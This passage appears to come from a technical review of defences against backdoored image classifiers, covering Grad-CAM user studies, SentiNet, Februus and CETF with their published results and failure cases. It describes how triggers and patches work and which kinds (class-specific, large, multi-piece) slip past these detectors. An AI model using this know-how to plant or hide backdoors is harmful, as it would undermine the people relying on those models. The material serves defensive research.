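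A defender also can't count on the heatmap of an image without the trigger to show heat where the trigger would have been. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier of sheep and cows that had learned to rely on a red patch. It mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, and the Grad-CAM heatmap for that image showed no sign of the patch. The researchers found the patch by looking for the training images that had most influenced the prediction.

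### The first human studies of Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies of their method with people recruited online. In both, they used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse heatmap by a finer pixel-level map produced by guided backpropagation, so they didn't test the plain heatmap that most backdoor researchers use.

In the first study, 43 people looked at visualisations of photographs that each contained two kinds of object and said which of the two the visualisation showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone. Adding Grad-CAM clearly helped, but guessing would be right about half the time.

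The second study, on trust, compared AlexNet with VGG-16, the more accurate network (79.09 against 69.20 on a standard score). The researchers used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so participants could not use the predictions to judge which network was better. They showed 54 people a visualisation from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

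Neither study tested whether people could find something hidden. People in the trust study might even rate a backdoored network highly, since such a network's heatmaps for clean images can look sensible.

### Cues that nobody warned the viewer about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a situation closer to a defender's in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked whether explanations reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation when the user does not know what to look for. A spurious correlation is an accidental link in the training data between a label and something irrelevant, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray.

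The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They made each defective network by adding one cue (a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class.

These cues closely resemble triggers. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured the share that switched to the class linked to the cue. This measure is nearly the same as the attack success rate. They called a network "spurious" if the share was above 85%, and "normal" if it was below 10% for every cue and class. The labels stayed correct, as in a clean-label attack.

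A trigger should be harder to find than an accidental cue such as a hospital tag. The main difference is that the tag may well appear in the ordinary images a user tests, whereas an attacker keeps the trigger out of them. The attacker can also choose an inconspicuous pattern.

Adebayo and colleagues tested four saliency methods that score individual pixels. They did not test Grad-CAM. They measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal map that marked only the cue, using a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high. For the tag, they also scored heatmaps from normal networks, which ignored it:

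| Method | Bone age: relies on tag / ignores it | Knees: relies / ignores | Dogs: relies / ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag in networks that relied on it, but almost as much in networks that did not. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for the normal network than for the defective one. Anyone who took a highlighted tag as proof of a defect would have wrongly labeled many normal networks defective.

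Grad-CAM may not produce these false alarms, since the clean network's heatmaps hardly changed when the square appeared in the traffic-sign comparison. But that comparison used only a handful of pictures, and Grad-CAM can also highlight regions that a network does not use, as it did in the experiments with an altered VGG-16.

All four methods failed when the background was blurred. Their heatmaps had a similarity of 0.13 to 0.35 to the ideal map, even though the networks relied heavily on the blur and the images contained it. A blurred background covers a large area and has no outline, so it resembles a spread-out trigger more than a sticker.

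The researchers also compared defective and normal networks on images without any cue. For the tag, three of the methods produced noticeably different heatmaps for the two networks, with similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42. But a user usually has no normal copy of the model to compare with, and the difference would not reveal a tag that is not in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can confirm a visible cue the user already suspects, provided the image contains the cue and the heatmap is for the class linked to it.

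### Whether people reject a defective model

The same paper includes a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, others saw one of two types of explanation without heatmaps, and a control group saw only the predictions.

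Without a warning about spurious cues, people who saw only predictions gave both the normal and the defective model a median rating of 4. With heatmaps, the median for the defective model fell to 3, while the normal model stayed at 4. The heatmaps made people more doubtful, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and a defender needs people to reject the model. Adding a warning left the defective model's median at 3. It fell to 2 only when a warning was combined with TCAV, a method that tests how much a class depends on a concept the user names in advance.

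*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) did test Grad-CAM, and its results were more encouraging. One experiment used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of by the animal. The 242 participants studied five images at a time with the classifier's answers, and most also saw heatmaps. They then predicted its answers on seven new images without heatmaps. After three rounds, people who had learned with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no heatmaps. Grad-CAM was the most useful of the six methods in this experiment.

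Grad-CAM heatmaps did not help people when the classifier confused two similar species, the kit fox and the red fox. In the last round, people who had seen the heatmaps were right 54.1% of the time, compared with 58.8% for people who had not, and none of the six methods made a significant difference. Colin and colleagues argue that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know which feature of the ears the classifier used. A sticker on a stop sign is an easier case because people can see what is wrong once they look at the right place.

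Participants in the husky experiment had another advantage over a defender looking for a trigger. Every photograph has a background, so each heatmap gave them another chance to notice the pattern, but a defender may have no images that contain the trigger.

In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency methods and found the most consistent benefits in tasks where people looked for biases or bugs. She also describes risks that matter for backdoor detection. Experts who had found one apparent problem in a few examples sometimes stopped searching for others. In one study, heatmaps helped people recognise when a model relied on an artefact in the data but were less helpful for establishing that it did not, which again suggests a risk of false alarms.

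A viewer who notices a cue must also recognize it as a fault. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. The explanations were sets of images that the AI supposedly treated as similar, rather than heatmaps. When all of these images shared the original's irrelevant background, a sign that the AI was using it, the average rating was 55.0 out of 100. When the backgrounds varied, it was 53.6, and the difference was not significant. The instructions had warned participants that too much similarity might mean the AI would fail on other images, yet only five of them clearly preferred varied backgrounds. A bomb sticker on a stop sign would probably arouse more suspicion than a familiar stretch of railway, but an attacker can choose a trigger that fits the scene.

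Another recent user study, in *MorphoSHAP* (2026), asked 43 people to name the object in an image from its heatmap and a masked copy, using four methods including Grad-CAM. This tests whether a heatmap shows the object, but a defender needs it to show the trigger, which may be elsewhere in the image. None of these user studies gave people a backdoored network and asked them to find an unknown trigger.

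People may also miss information in the heatmaps. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) responded to Adebayo and colleagues by replacing the human viewer with a trained classifier. For each of three cues (a corner square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the heatmaps of 70 networks of each kind, then sorted heatmaps from the remaining 30 of each kind. They used Integrated Gradients, not Grad-CAM, on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes.

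The classifier was right at least 98.7% of the time for every cue on coloured 3D shapes, and between 71.7% and 83.1% of the time on plain 2D shapes. It succeeded with the 3D shapes even on images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes, where Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the heatmaps that a person could use. However, the classifier had a large advantage because it had learned from dozens of networks with the same cue it had to detect. A defender who has one downloaded model and doesn't know the trigger would first have to build such a collection of networks and guess which triggers to include.

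## How SentiNet flags a suspicious image

SentiNet checks each image a classifier receives for an object that determines the classifier's answer regardless of what else the image shows. Chou and colleagues published it in 2018 and revised it in 2020. Grad-CAM first picks out a suspect region, and a second stage tests whether pasting that region onto other images changes the classifier's answers for them. The second stage is necessary because Grad-CAM highlights regions in clean images too. The defender needs a set of clean images (100 in the published tests) but no example of the trigger.

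### Finding a suspect region

SentiNet first looks for other classes in the image. A picture of a dog with a trigger still shows most of the dog, so the network should classify a part without the trigger as "dog". SentiNet cuts the image into segments with selective search, an algorithm that follows the edges and patterns in a picture. It runs the network on each segment and keeps the most confident predictions that differ from the prediction for the whole image. Chou and colleagues recommend keeping slightly more predictions than the usual number of classes per image. They kept two for ImageNet photographs, which show about 1.5 classes each.

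Next, SentiNet draws a Grad-CAM heatmap for the class the network predicted, $y$, and turns it into a mask with the same 15% threshold that Selvaraju and colleagues used. This mask, $M_y$, may be too large. In one face-recognition example it covered both the trigger and the person's face. SentiNet therefore draws a mask $M_p$ for each other class $p$ and subtracts it:

$$R_p = M_y \setminus M_p$$

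The region $R_p$ contains the points that support the predicted class but not class $p$. SentiNet also keeps the full mask $M_y$ as a candidate.

Subtraction works well if the trigger supports only the target class, as the sticker did in the 4×4 example. It is riskier when the trigger sits on top of the object. One coarse heatmap cell may cover parts of both, so subtracting the object's mask could remove part of the trigger. Guo and colleagues note that the method also assumes a small trigger with recognisable edges, so that segmentation can separate it from the rest of the picture.

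### Testing whether the region takes over other images

SentiNet pastes the suspect region onto $N$ clean images, runs the network on each, and counts how many it classifies as $y$, the class it gave the image under test. This count, $F$, should be high for a universal trigger, whereas pasting a dog's ear onto a picture of a car should rarely make the network classify the picture as a dog.

The count alone can mislead when the region is large. If the region contains most of a dog, it will hide whatever was in the clean image and leave the network little else to recognise. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with the same region filled with random noise, and averages the network's confidence in its top answer:

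$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{conf}(x_i \text{ with noise in the region})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th clean image. The noise covers as much of the image as the suspect region did but contains nothing the network should recognise. If $C$ stays high, the region was too small or too far from the main object to disrupt the network much just by covering part of the image. A high $F$ together with a high $C$ therefore suggests that the region's content changed the network's answers.

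To set the threshold, SentiNet computes both measures for clean images and plots one point per image. It divides one axis into intervals, takes the highest point in each and fits a curve through these points. A few clean points lie beyond the curve, and SentiNet uses their distances from it to set a tolerance. It flags a new image if its point lies beyond the curve by more than that tolerance. Chou and colleagues chose this design because fitting a boundary between clean and attacked images would have required examples of the attack.

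### One triggered and one clean image

The numbers in this example are invented. A backdoored animal classifier has "bird" as its target class, and its heatmaps have 196 cells (14×14). The defender has 100 clean test images and two images to check. The first shows a dog with a trigger sticker in the corner, and the second is an unaltered photograph of a large bird. The network classifies both as "bird".

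| Step | Dog with sticker | Clean picture of a bird |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in the "bird" mask | 14 (6 on the sticker, 8 on the dog's head) | 70, all on the bird |
| Cells left after subtracting the other classes | 6 | 60 |
| Clean images that change to "bird" | 93 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Average confidence with noise in the region | 0.88 | 0.41 |

In the first picture, the classifier labels some segments "dog". The mask for that class covers the dog's head, so subtracting it leaves only the sticker. In the second picture, the other proposed classes are weak guesses, and subtracting their masks removes little of the bird.

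A count threshold of 50 would flag both pictures, but the noise test separates them. The bird's region covers almost a third of the image, and noise of that size leaves the network with low confidence in its prediction. The sticker's region is small enough that the network's confidence stays high when noise replaces it.

Suppose that regions from clean images change at most 12 answers when their confidence is near 0.88, and at most 65 when it is near 0.41. The bird then falls inside the boundary and the sticker far outside it. The pasting tests were needed to identify the malicious region because Grad-CAM found a hot region in both pictures.

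### Results on two backdoored networks

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two compromised networks and one untampered network. They measured detection only on attacks that succeeded, so a triggered image that failed to fool the network did not count as a miss. In each test, they pasted the suspicious regions onto 100 clean images.

| Test | Successful attacks detected | Clean images wrongly flagged |
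|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, square trigger | 365 of 368 (99.2%) | 1 of 400 (0.3%) |
| Road signs, flower trigger | 114 of 134 (85%) | 19 of 145 (13.1%) |
| ImageNet photographs, one patch | 333 of 338 (98.5%) | 4.8% of 400 |
| ImageNet photographs, two patches | 99.2% of 369 | 4.8% of 400 |
| Video of a printed patch | 93.7% of 541 frames | 9.8% of 610 frames |

The face-recognition network was a VGG-16. After it was trained, an attacker changed its weights so that it identified almost anyone as the actor A.J. Buckley when a coloured square appeared in the bottom right corner of the image. SentiNet missed three of these attacks. Replacing the random noise with a checker pattern raised the number of false alarms from one to two, so the choice between them made little difference here.

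The square should be relatively easy for Grad-CAM to isolate, because the attacker had built it to excite particular neurons strongly and it always sat in a corner, away from most of the face.

Gu and colleagues had trained the road-sign network on poisoned images, with the yellow flower as the trigger. Chou and colleagues placed the flower just below the word "stop" on 145 signs. SentiNet missed 20 of the 134 successful attacks and falsely flagged about one in eight clean stop signs. With so few images, chance could move either rate by about six percentage points, but the result would still be clearly worse than on faces.

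Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to coarser heatmaps. The layer they used for Grad-CAM had 12×12 cells in the road-sign network and 16×16 in the face network, so each cell in the road-sign network covered nearly twice as large a share of the image. A mask of larger cells is more likely to include parts of the sign along with the flower. Pasting that mixture onto other images affects both the count and the confidence.

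The explanation is plausible, but SentiNet did not test it by changing the grid size in one network. The flower also lay on the sign, where it is harder to separate from the object. The training data is another possible cause. Gu and colleagues had put the trigger on stop signs, while SentiNet pasted the suspect region onto signs drawn equally from every class. If the flower worked less well on warning and speed-limit signs, SentiNet would have counted fewer changed answers even with a perfect mask.

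### Patches that need no backdoor

The other tests used adversarial patches, which are images computed to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. A patch has a similar effect to a localised, universal trigger, so SentiNet can look for both in the same way. These tests show how well SentiNet handles small objects that control the network's prediction, but they are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

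In the ImageNet tests, a patch made a VGG-16 classify 338 of 400 photographs as "toaster". The patch covered about a quarter of each photograph, at a random position. When Chou and colleagues used two patches at once, Grad-CAM produced separate masks that covered substantial parts of both in 97.4% of cases. This is one of the few figures in the study about the heatmap itself, though a patch of that size is easy to locate.

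The SentiNet paper also tested a printed patch, filmed beside a banana from various positions and angles. On its own, the network recognised the banana in all 610 frames without the patch and was fooled in all 541 frames with it. SentiNet detected the patch in 93.7% of the patched frames and let through 90.2% of the clean ones, leaving about 34 missed frames and 60 false alarms. A majority vote over every ten frames removed all these errors.

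The vote is a sensible use of video because a car's camera would also record the same sign many times. But frames from one video resemble each other, so the experiment is closer to a test of one patch and one banana than to more than a thousand separate trials.

Chou and colleagues report an average detection rate of 96.22%, with an average of 95.36% of clean images passed. These averages cover five digital tests and exclude the printed patch. Two of the tests use the face network, one for each kind of filling, and two use the ImageNet network. The fifth uses the only network with a backdoor learned from poisoned training images, so its 85% is more informative than the average for a defender worried about poisoned training data.

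### Tests by other researchers

In *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) rebuilt SentiNet and came close to the published result for patches, detecting 98.11% of them with a false alarm rate of about 4%. They then varied the number of images used to compute the patch. A patch computed from one image may work on little else, but using many images tends to produce one that also works on new images.

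SentiNet detected 81.28% of medium-sized patches in the bottom right corner when they were computed from one image, 99.48% when they were computed from four and 100% when they were computed from sixteen. For patches at random positions, the rates were 58.99%, 87.47% and 88.92%. SentiNet therefore did better against patches that worked on more images, as expected from its pasting test.

Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2021), in *Jujutsu*, obtained a lower detection rate for SentiNet of 73.04%, with 7.66% false alarms. Their patches covered only 5% to 7% of the image, compared with about 25% in the original study. They say SentiNet could not reliably locate the patch. One reason may be that the heatmap's cells are large. They used a ResNet-50, whose last feature maps normally have 7×7 cells, so a patch covering 5% of the image has the area of only about two and a half cells.

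Their own detector uses the same two stages but replaces Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, a finer saliency method. It draws a box around the most salient area and pastes the contents onto the least important part of two clean images. It then repaints the suspect area in the original image and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. With this added step, it flagged 96.89% of the patches with 1.74% false alarms. The pasting test therefore does not depend on Grad-CAM, but the two systems differ in too many ways to credit the improvement to the heatmap alone.

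Chen and colleagues also show how a harmless region can be mistaken for an attack. Their detector cut a Chihuahua out of one photograph and pasted it into a picture of a dowitcher, a wading bird. The network classified the combined image as "Chihuahua", as it had the original photograph, so the detector raised a false alarm. Before the repainting step, the false alarm rate was about 4% on ImageNet, 8% to 9% on a ten-class version of it, about 0.5% on photographs of places, and zero on celebrity faces. A region cut from a picture of a small animal can contain the whole animal, while one cut from a face or a landscape usually contains only a fragment of what the network recognises.

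SentiNet's noise test would not necessarily prevent this error. A whole object can be small enough to leave the rest of the picture visible, and then both measures will be high. Khaddaj and colleagues describe a tennis ball that changes a classifier's answer without any tampering, and it would be hard to distinguish from a trigger with these tests.

*Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) tested SentiNet against backdoors hidden in visual prompts, which are learned patterns of pixels that users add to every input to adapt a large pre-trained model. On CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, SentiNet missed 35.2% of triggered inputs and rejected around 10% of clean ones.

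### Triggers that do not work on every image

The pasting test assumes that the trigger is universal, meaning that it works on any image. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that attacks made of several separate pieces could be a problem, as could patches tied to a particular image. The heatmap may correctly mark a patch tied to one image, but the patch will have little effect on the other images, so the count will stay low.

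Li and colleagues found an extreme case in face recognition. They generated patterned spectacle frames that made a network mistake particular people for someone else. SentiNet flagged only 0.72% of 978 successful attacks, because pasting the suspect region onto other faces rarely changed the network's answer.

A backdoor can have the same property. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) tested SentiNet on triggers that work on only one class of German traffic sign, and supplied the exact trigger region instead of using Grad-CAM to find it. SentiNet still could not separate the triggered images from the clean ones. The failure came entirely from the second stage, so better heatmaps would not have helped.

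### Large and semi-transparent patches

SentiNet is also less reliable when the patch takes up much of the image. A large region covers the object in the clean images, so the confidence $C$ falls even when noise replaces the patch. The attack then looks like the large bird in the worked example, which also changes many answers partly by covering the original object.

Chou and colleagues varied the size and transparency of their patches. Some large, semi-transparent patches fell on the clean side of the boundary but still fooled the network about 90% of the time. They concluded that SentiNet suits small attacks and has difficulty with very large objects.

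SentiNet looks for regions that influence the classification more than their size would explain, but this criterion becomes less useful for distinguishing attacks from ordinary objects as the region grows. For example, a large enough picture of a real toaster will make the network classify an image as "toaster" wherever someone pastes it, and people wouldn't normally call that an attack.

### Running time

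Chou and colleagues estimate that SentiNet adds about 2.5 seconds per image. This includes about 2 seconds for selective search, 0.4 seconds for Grad-CAM, and 0.1 seconds for running the network on the test images. The last figure is what they would expect from an efficient implementation. Their own implementation took about 2.5 seconds for that step, so the measured total was nearer 5 seconds.

Other researchers report longer times. Li and colleagues measured 7.73 seconds per image. *Februus* (2019), which describes a system for removing triggers instead of just flagging them, gives 23.3 seconds for SentiNet. The studies used different graphics cards and software, so the figures do not show which step caused the difference. Guo and colleagues put the total at three times the network's normal running time, which is hard to reconcile with any of these measurements unless the network is very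 slow.

Even 2.5 seconds is too long for a car approaching a stop sign, since *Februus* puts the acceptable delay in autonomous driving at around 0.1 seconds. Chou and colleagues consider SentiNet fast enough for face recognition but potentially impractical for driving. They decided against segmenting images with a neural network, which can take as little as 0.02 seconds, because an attacker can manipulate the segments too.

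### Attackers who know about the detector

In tests against an informed attacker, Chou and colleagues found that hiding a patch from the heatmap usually weakened the attack. The network in these tests was fixed and untampered, so the results do not show what an attacker who also controls the training could do.

### Use in later research

Researchers still use SentiNet for comparison. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a shared collection of code for testing attacks and defences, includes it among seven methods for detecting poisoned samples. The collection also offers Grad-CAM as a separate analysis tool.

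Not all newer detectors start from a heatmap. *DetectViT* (2026) is designed for vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information from them using many parallel units called attention heads. It looks for unusual disagreement between the heads and flags an image if either of two scores passes its threshold. Its tests include a blended trigger as well as patch triggers, whereas SentiNet needs a region it can cut out and paste.

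## How Februus and later methods remove the trigger from an image

A detector like SentiNet can only accept or reject an image, but some systems need an answer every time. A car that rejects an image of a stop sign, for example, still has to decide whether to stop. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe designed *Februus* (2020) for such systems. It cuts the region with the highest Grad-CAM values out of every image, fills the hole with plausible content and passes the result to the same backdoored classifier. If the cut removed the trigger, the backdoor does not activate.

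### Cutting and repainting

Februus computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class and scales it to between 0 and 1. It then replaces the region above a chosen cut-off with a grey box. Leaving the box in place can lower the classifier's accuracy by as much as 10%, so a second network fills in the missing part of the image.

The second network is a generative adversarial network. Its generator fills the hole and trains against two discriminators, which learn to tell filled images from real ones. One discriminator receives the whole image and the other only the filled patch, so the filling has to match the rest of the image and look realistic in detail. Training also penalises the generator for differences between its filling and the original pixels.

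The defender trains this network on clean images with grey masks of random size at random positions, because the defender doesn't know in advance where a trigger will be. The images need no labels because each original supplies the missing pixels.

### Choosing how much to cut

The defender sets the cut-off once for each task, before using the system. Doan and colleagues chose the cut-off that removed the most from the images while lowering accuracy on held-out clean images by less than 2%. This step needs labels. The resulting cut-offs were 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and for faces, 0.8 for German traffic signs and 0.5 for Belgian ones.

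Februus removes and repaints every hot region without first checking whether it contains a trigger. On a clean image, this usually removes part of the object, so the repainting has to be good enough for the classifier to still recognise it. Uncertainty about whether a hot region contains a trigger therefore leads to some extra misclassifications of clean images instead of false alarms.

Those mistakes can still outnumber the attacks. On the German signs, accuracy on clean images fell from 96.78% to 95.13%. With the same drop, the road camera that sees one triggered image in 10,000 would make about 165 extra errors for every attack stopped.

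The rule also uses only clean images. It limits the damage to them, but the defender can't use it to check whether the cut is big enough to cover a trigger.

### Results on four datasets

Doan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images for each network. They pasted the triggers on digitally and made each one work on images of any class.

| Dataset and network | Trigger | Attack success, before / after | Accuracy on clean images, before / after | Accuracy on triggered images after |
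|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer network | Flower | 100% / 0.25% | 90.79% / 90.18% | 90.08% |
| German signs, 9-layer network | Post-it note | 100% / 0.00% | 96.78% / 95.13% | 96.64% |
| Belgian signs, ResNet-18 | Flower | 100% / 0.12% | 97.04% / 95.60% | 96.98% |
| Faces of 170 people, VGG-16 | Flag badge or tattoo | 100% / 0.00% | 91.86% / 91.79% | 91.78% |

As the last column shows, Februus stopped the network from giving the attacker's label and let it give the correct one about as often as it would on clean images.

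On both sets of signs, the network classified repaired triggered images more accurately than repaired clean ones, probably because the cut removes mostly the sticker from a triggered image but part of the sign from a clean one. This difference in accuracy is indirect evidence that Grad-CAM found the triggers.

These triggers suited Grad-CAM because each covered one compact area, as little as 2% of the picture for the Belgian signs, and worked every time.

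On a desktop graphics card, Februus took 6.32 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 29.86 on faces. Both times are well within the 0.1-second limit for driving, unlike SentiNet's.

### Several triggers, partial triggers and large triggers

Doan and colleagues ran most of their harder tests on the face network. In one, the flags of Vietnam and Britain were both triggers for the same target class, and Februus reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.01%. When different triggers led to different target classes, the rate fell to 0.04%. A trigger made of separate pieces still worked on 0.32% of images after Februus.

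Februus was less effective against a trigger that worked only for some classes. The researchers trained the network to react to the trigger mainly in images of 50 of the 170 people. Februus reduced the attack success rate for these people from 97.95% to 15.24%, and the network identified 83.61% of the repaired triggered images correctly. Removing a larger region from each image would have stopped more attacks but reduced accuracy.

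The heat is less concentrated, possibly because the network's output depends on both the face and the trigger. Removal still has an advantage over SentiNet's pasting test here, because cutting such a trigger out of the original image can restore the correct prediction.

Large triggers make the repainting harder. When Doan and colleagues enlarged the Post-it note on the German signs to cover a quarter of the picture, the attack success rate after repair was only 1.93%, but accuracy fell to 80.61%. Accuracy began to fall once the trigger covered more than about 14% of the image, because removing it left too little of the sign for the generator to reconstruct reliably.

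When Doan and colleagues tried to train backdoors that stayed hidden from Grad-CAM, the networks lost accuracy, attack success or confidence in their predictions.

### What other researchers found when they tested it

Later tests of Februus gave much less consistent results. For example, *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) applied it to three backdoored networks. Februus reduced the attack success rate to 0.49% on a ResNet-20 for German traffic signs and to 3.48% on a MobileNet for faces, but the rate was still 92.83% on a VGG-16 for faces.

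The VGG-16 attack used a square that the attacker had computed to excite particular neurons. Zhou and colleagues say the square was relatively large and Grad-CAM did not always highlight all of it, so the part that Februus left behind still worked as a trigger. SentiNet had detected nearly all attacks with the same kind of trigger on a VGG-16 face network. The two results are compatible because SentiNet can raise an alarm by pasting a single working fragment onto other images, while removal has to destroy every working fragment.

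Placing more than one complete trigger in an image causes a similar problem. When Zhou and colleagues pasted two flags onto a face, 28.50% of attacks still succeeded after Februus was applied, and with three flags 50.90% did. They attribute this to Grad-CAM not always highlighting all the triggers at once. The result need not conflict with the 0.32% attack success rate that Doan and colleagues measured for a trigger in several pieces. Removing one piece may be enough if the pieces work only together, but if each flag works alone, any flag left in the image can still activate the backdoor.

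In the same tests, accuracy on clean images fell sharply, from 99.97% to 77.02% on the signs and from 93.30% to 75.56% on the MobileNet. A cut-off chosen by the original 2% rule should have prevented such a large loss. Either Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off differently or their generator repainted less well, so their figures may understate how well a carefully tuned Februus works.

*Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks* (May, Tatro and colleagues, 2023) tested Februus on CIFAR-10 with a small patch trigger. On a ResNet-50, Februus reduced the attack success rate to 11% but lowered accuracy on clean images by 13 percentage points. On two other kinds of network, the attack success rate was 10% after Februus, and clean accuracy fell by only one point.

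The remaining 10% or 11% may not represent real attacks. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so if the test images included the target class, about a tenth of them would count as successful attacks even if the trigger were removed perfectly.

That explanation does not explain the results for the other triggers. After Februus was applied, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time with a trigger computed to activate chosen neurons, similar to the one on the VGG-16, and 74% and 88% of the time with two triggers that covered the whole image.

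### When the hottest region misses the trigger

Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) tested an even simpler defence in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*. They covered the hottest point in the heatmap with a black square the size of the trigger, then ran the network again without repainting the square.

With Grad-CAM on a ResNet-18, this did not reduce the attack's success rate, which was 41.8% before and 42.6% after, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 66.67% to 55.37%. The hottest region did not include the trigger even in images where the attack had worked. Two other heatmap methods did no better on the same network.

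On the vision transformer ViT-Base, a heatmap based on the network's attention reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 16.4%. Subramanya and colleagues attribute the failure to convolutional networks rather than to the heatmap methods.

Their conclusion is too broad, since Februus worked with Grad-CAM on another ResNet-18. The attack is a more likely cause. The poisoned training images had correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers trained only the last layer, so the network could not develop a new feature map for the trigger, and the attack had to use existing features. It failed on more than half the images. The argument for a dominant hot spot depends on a strong trigger with its own feature maps, so it doesn't apply here.

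The transformer result also depends on the trigger. *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (2024) reports a later test on transformers trained on CIFAR-10. After part of the image was covered with a black square, 34.71% of attacks still succeeded when the trigger was a white patch, and 12.61% when it was a patterned patch.

### Searching for the trigger inside the hot region

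Zhou and colleagues do not trust a fixed heatmap threshold, because the right value depends on the size of the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. A poorly chosen threshold can capture only part of the trigger or include much of the clean image. Their method, CAM-focus Evolutionary Trigger Filter (CETF), uses Grad-CAM only to decide where to search.

CETF keeps the part of the heatmap above 0.7, draws a rectangle around it and enlarges the rectangle. The 0.7 threshold doesn't have to be accurate, because a search inside the enlarged rectangle finds the final region. Zhou and colleagues say the search could work without Grad-CAM, which they use to save time.

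The search uses differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. Each candidate is a smaller rectangle described by four numbers: two for the position of its corner, one for its height and one for its width. CETF starts with 40 random rectangles and repeats three steps:

1. For each rectangle $u$, it picks two others, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and computes a new one, $v = u + 0.3\,(u_1 - u_2)$.
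2. It makes an offspring by taking each of the four numbers from either $u$ or $v$, with equal probability.
3. It keeps whichever of $u$ and its offspring has the higher fitness.

The fitness formula rewards a rectangle for controlling the answer and penalises it for being large:

$$\text{fitness}(u) = 1000 \times \text{flag}(u) + 1000 \times \text{flips}(u) - \frac{s(u)^2}{S}$$

Here $\text{flag}(u)$ is 1 if filling the rectangle with the image's average colour changes the network's predicted class, and 0 otherwise. The term $\text{flips}(u)$ is the share of ten clean images that switch to the suspect image's class when CETF pastes the rectangle onto them. The rectangle's area is $s(u)$ and the image's area is $S$, both in pixels.

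The face images for the MobileNet were 160 pixels square, so $S$ is 25,600. The trigger is a round British flag, and a 40×40 rectangle that just covers it has an area of 1,600 and a penalty of 100. If this rectangle passes both tests perfectly, its fitness is 1,900. An 80×80 rectangle that also passes both perfectly has a penalty of 1,600 and a fitness of only 400. At 100×100 the penalty is about 3,906, so a rectangle that contains most of a face has a negative fitness even if it passes both tests perfectly.

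CETF looks for the smallest rectangle that has the trigger's effect, which may be only part of the trigger. For example, if a 20×20 piece of the flag passed both tests, its fitness would be about 1,994, higher than that of the rectangle around the complete flag.

The search stops after 100 generations, or earlier if the best score stops improving. CETF then pastes the best-scoring rectangle onto clean images at its original position. If more than half of them switch to the suspect image's class, CETF rejects the image as triggered. Unlike Februus, CETF has to decide whether each image is triggered, and its first stage doesn't recover the correct class.

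| Defence | German signs, ResNet-20 | Faces, VGG-16 | Faces, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.18% success / 99.97% accuracy | 100% / 95.52% | 99.39% / 93.30% |
| Februus | 0.49% / 77.02% | 92.83% / 89.59% | 3.48% / 75.56% |
| CETF | 0% / 99.97% | 0% / 94.77% | 0.72% / 93.10% |
| CETF and repair of the model | 0% / 99.97% | 0% / 95.59% | 0% / 96.22% |

CETF also stopped every attack with two or three flags and all but 0.38% of those with flags of random size. The improvement depends on a thorough search, since 15.49% of the attacks on the sign network succeeded when the population had 10 rectangles instead of 40.

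This is good evidence that a rough heatmap followed by a direct test of the region works better than a heatmap threshold alone. However, Zhou and colleagues tested the detector only on patch triggers that worked on any image. The pasting test is much like SentiNet's, so it probably has the same difficulty with triggers that work on only a few classes.

### Using the extracted trigger to repair the model

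Once CETF has detected a triggered image, the defender can use the extracted region, which is close to the trigger, to retrain the network. Zhou and colleagues pasted this region onto two clean images from each class, kept the correct labels and trained for three epochs. This teaches the network that the trigger does not indicate the class. The attack success rate fell to zero on all three networks (last row of the table).

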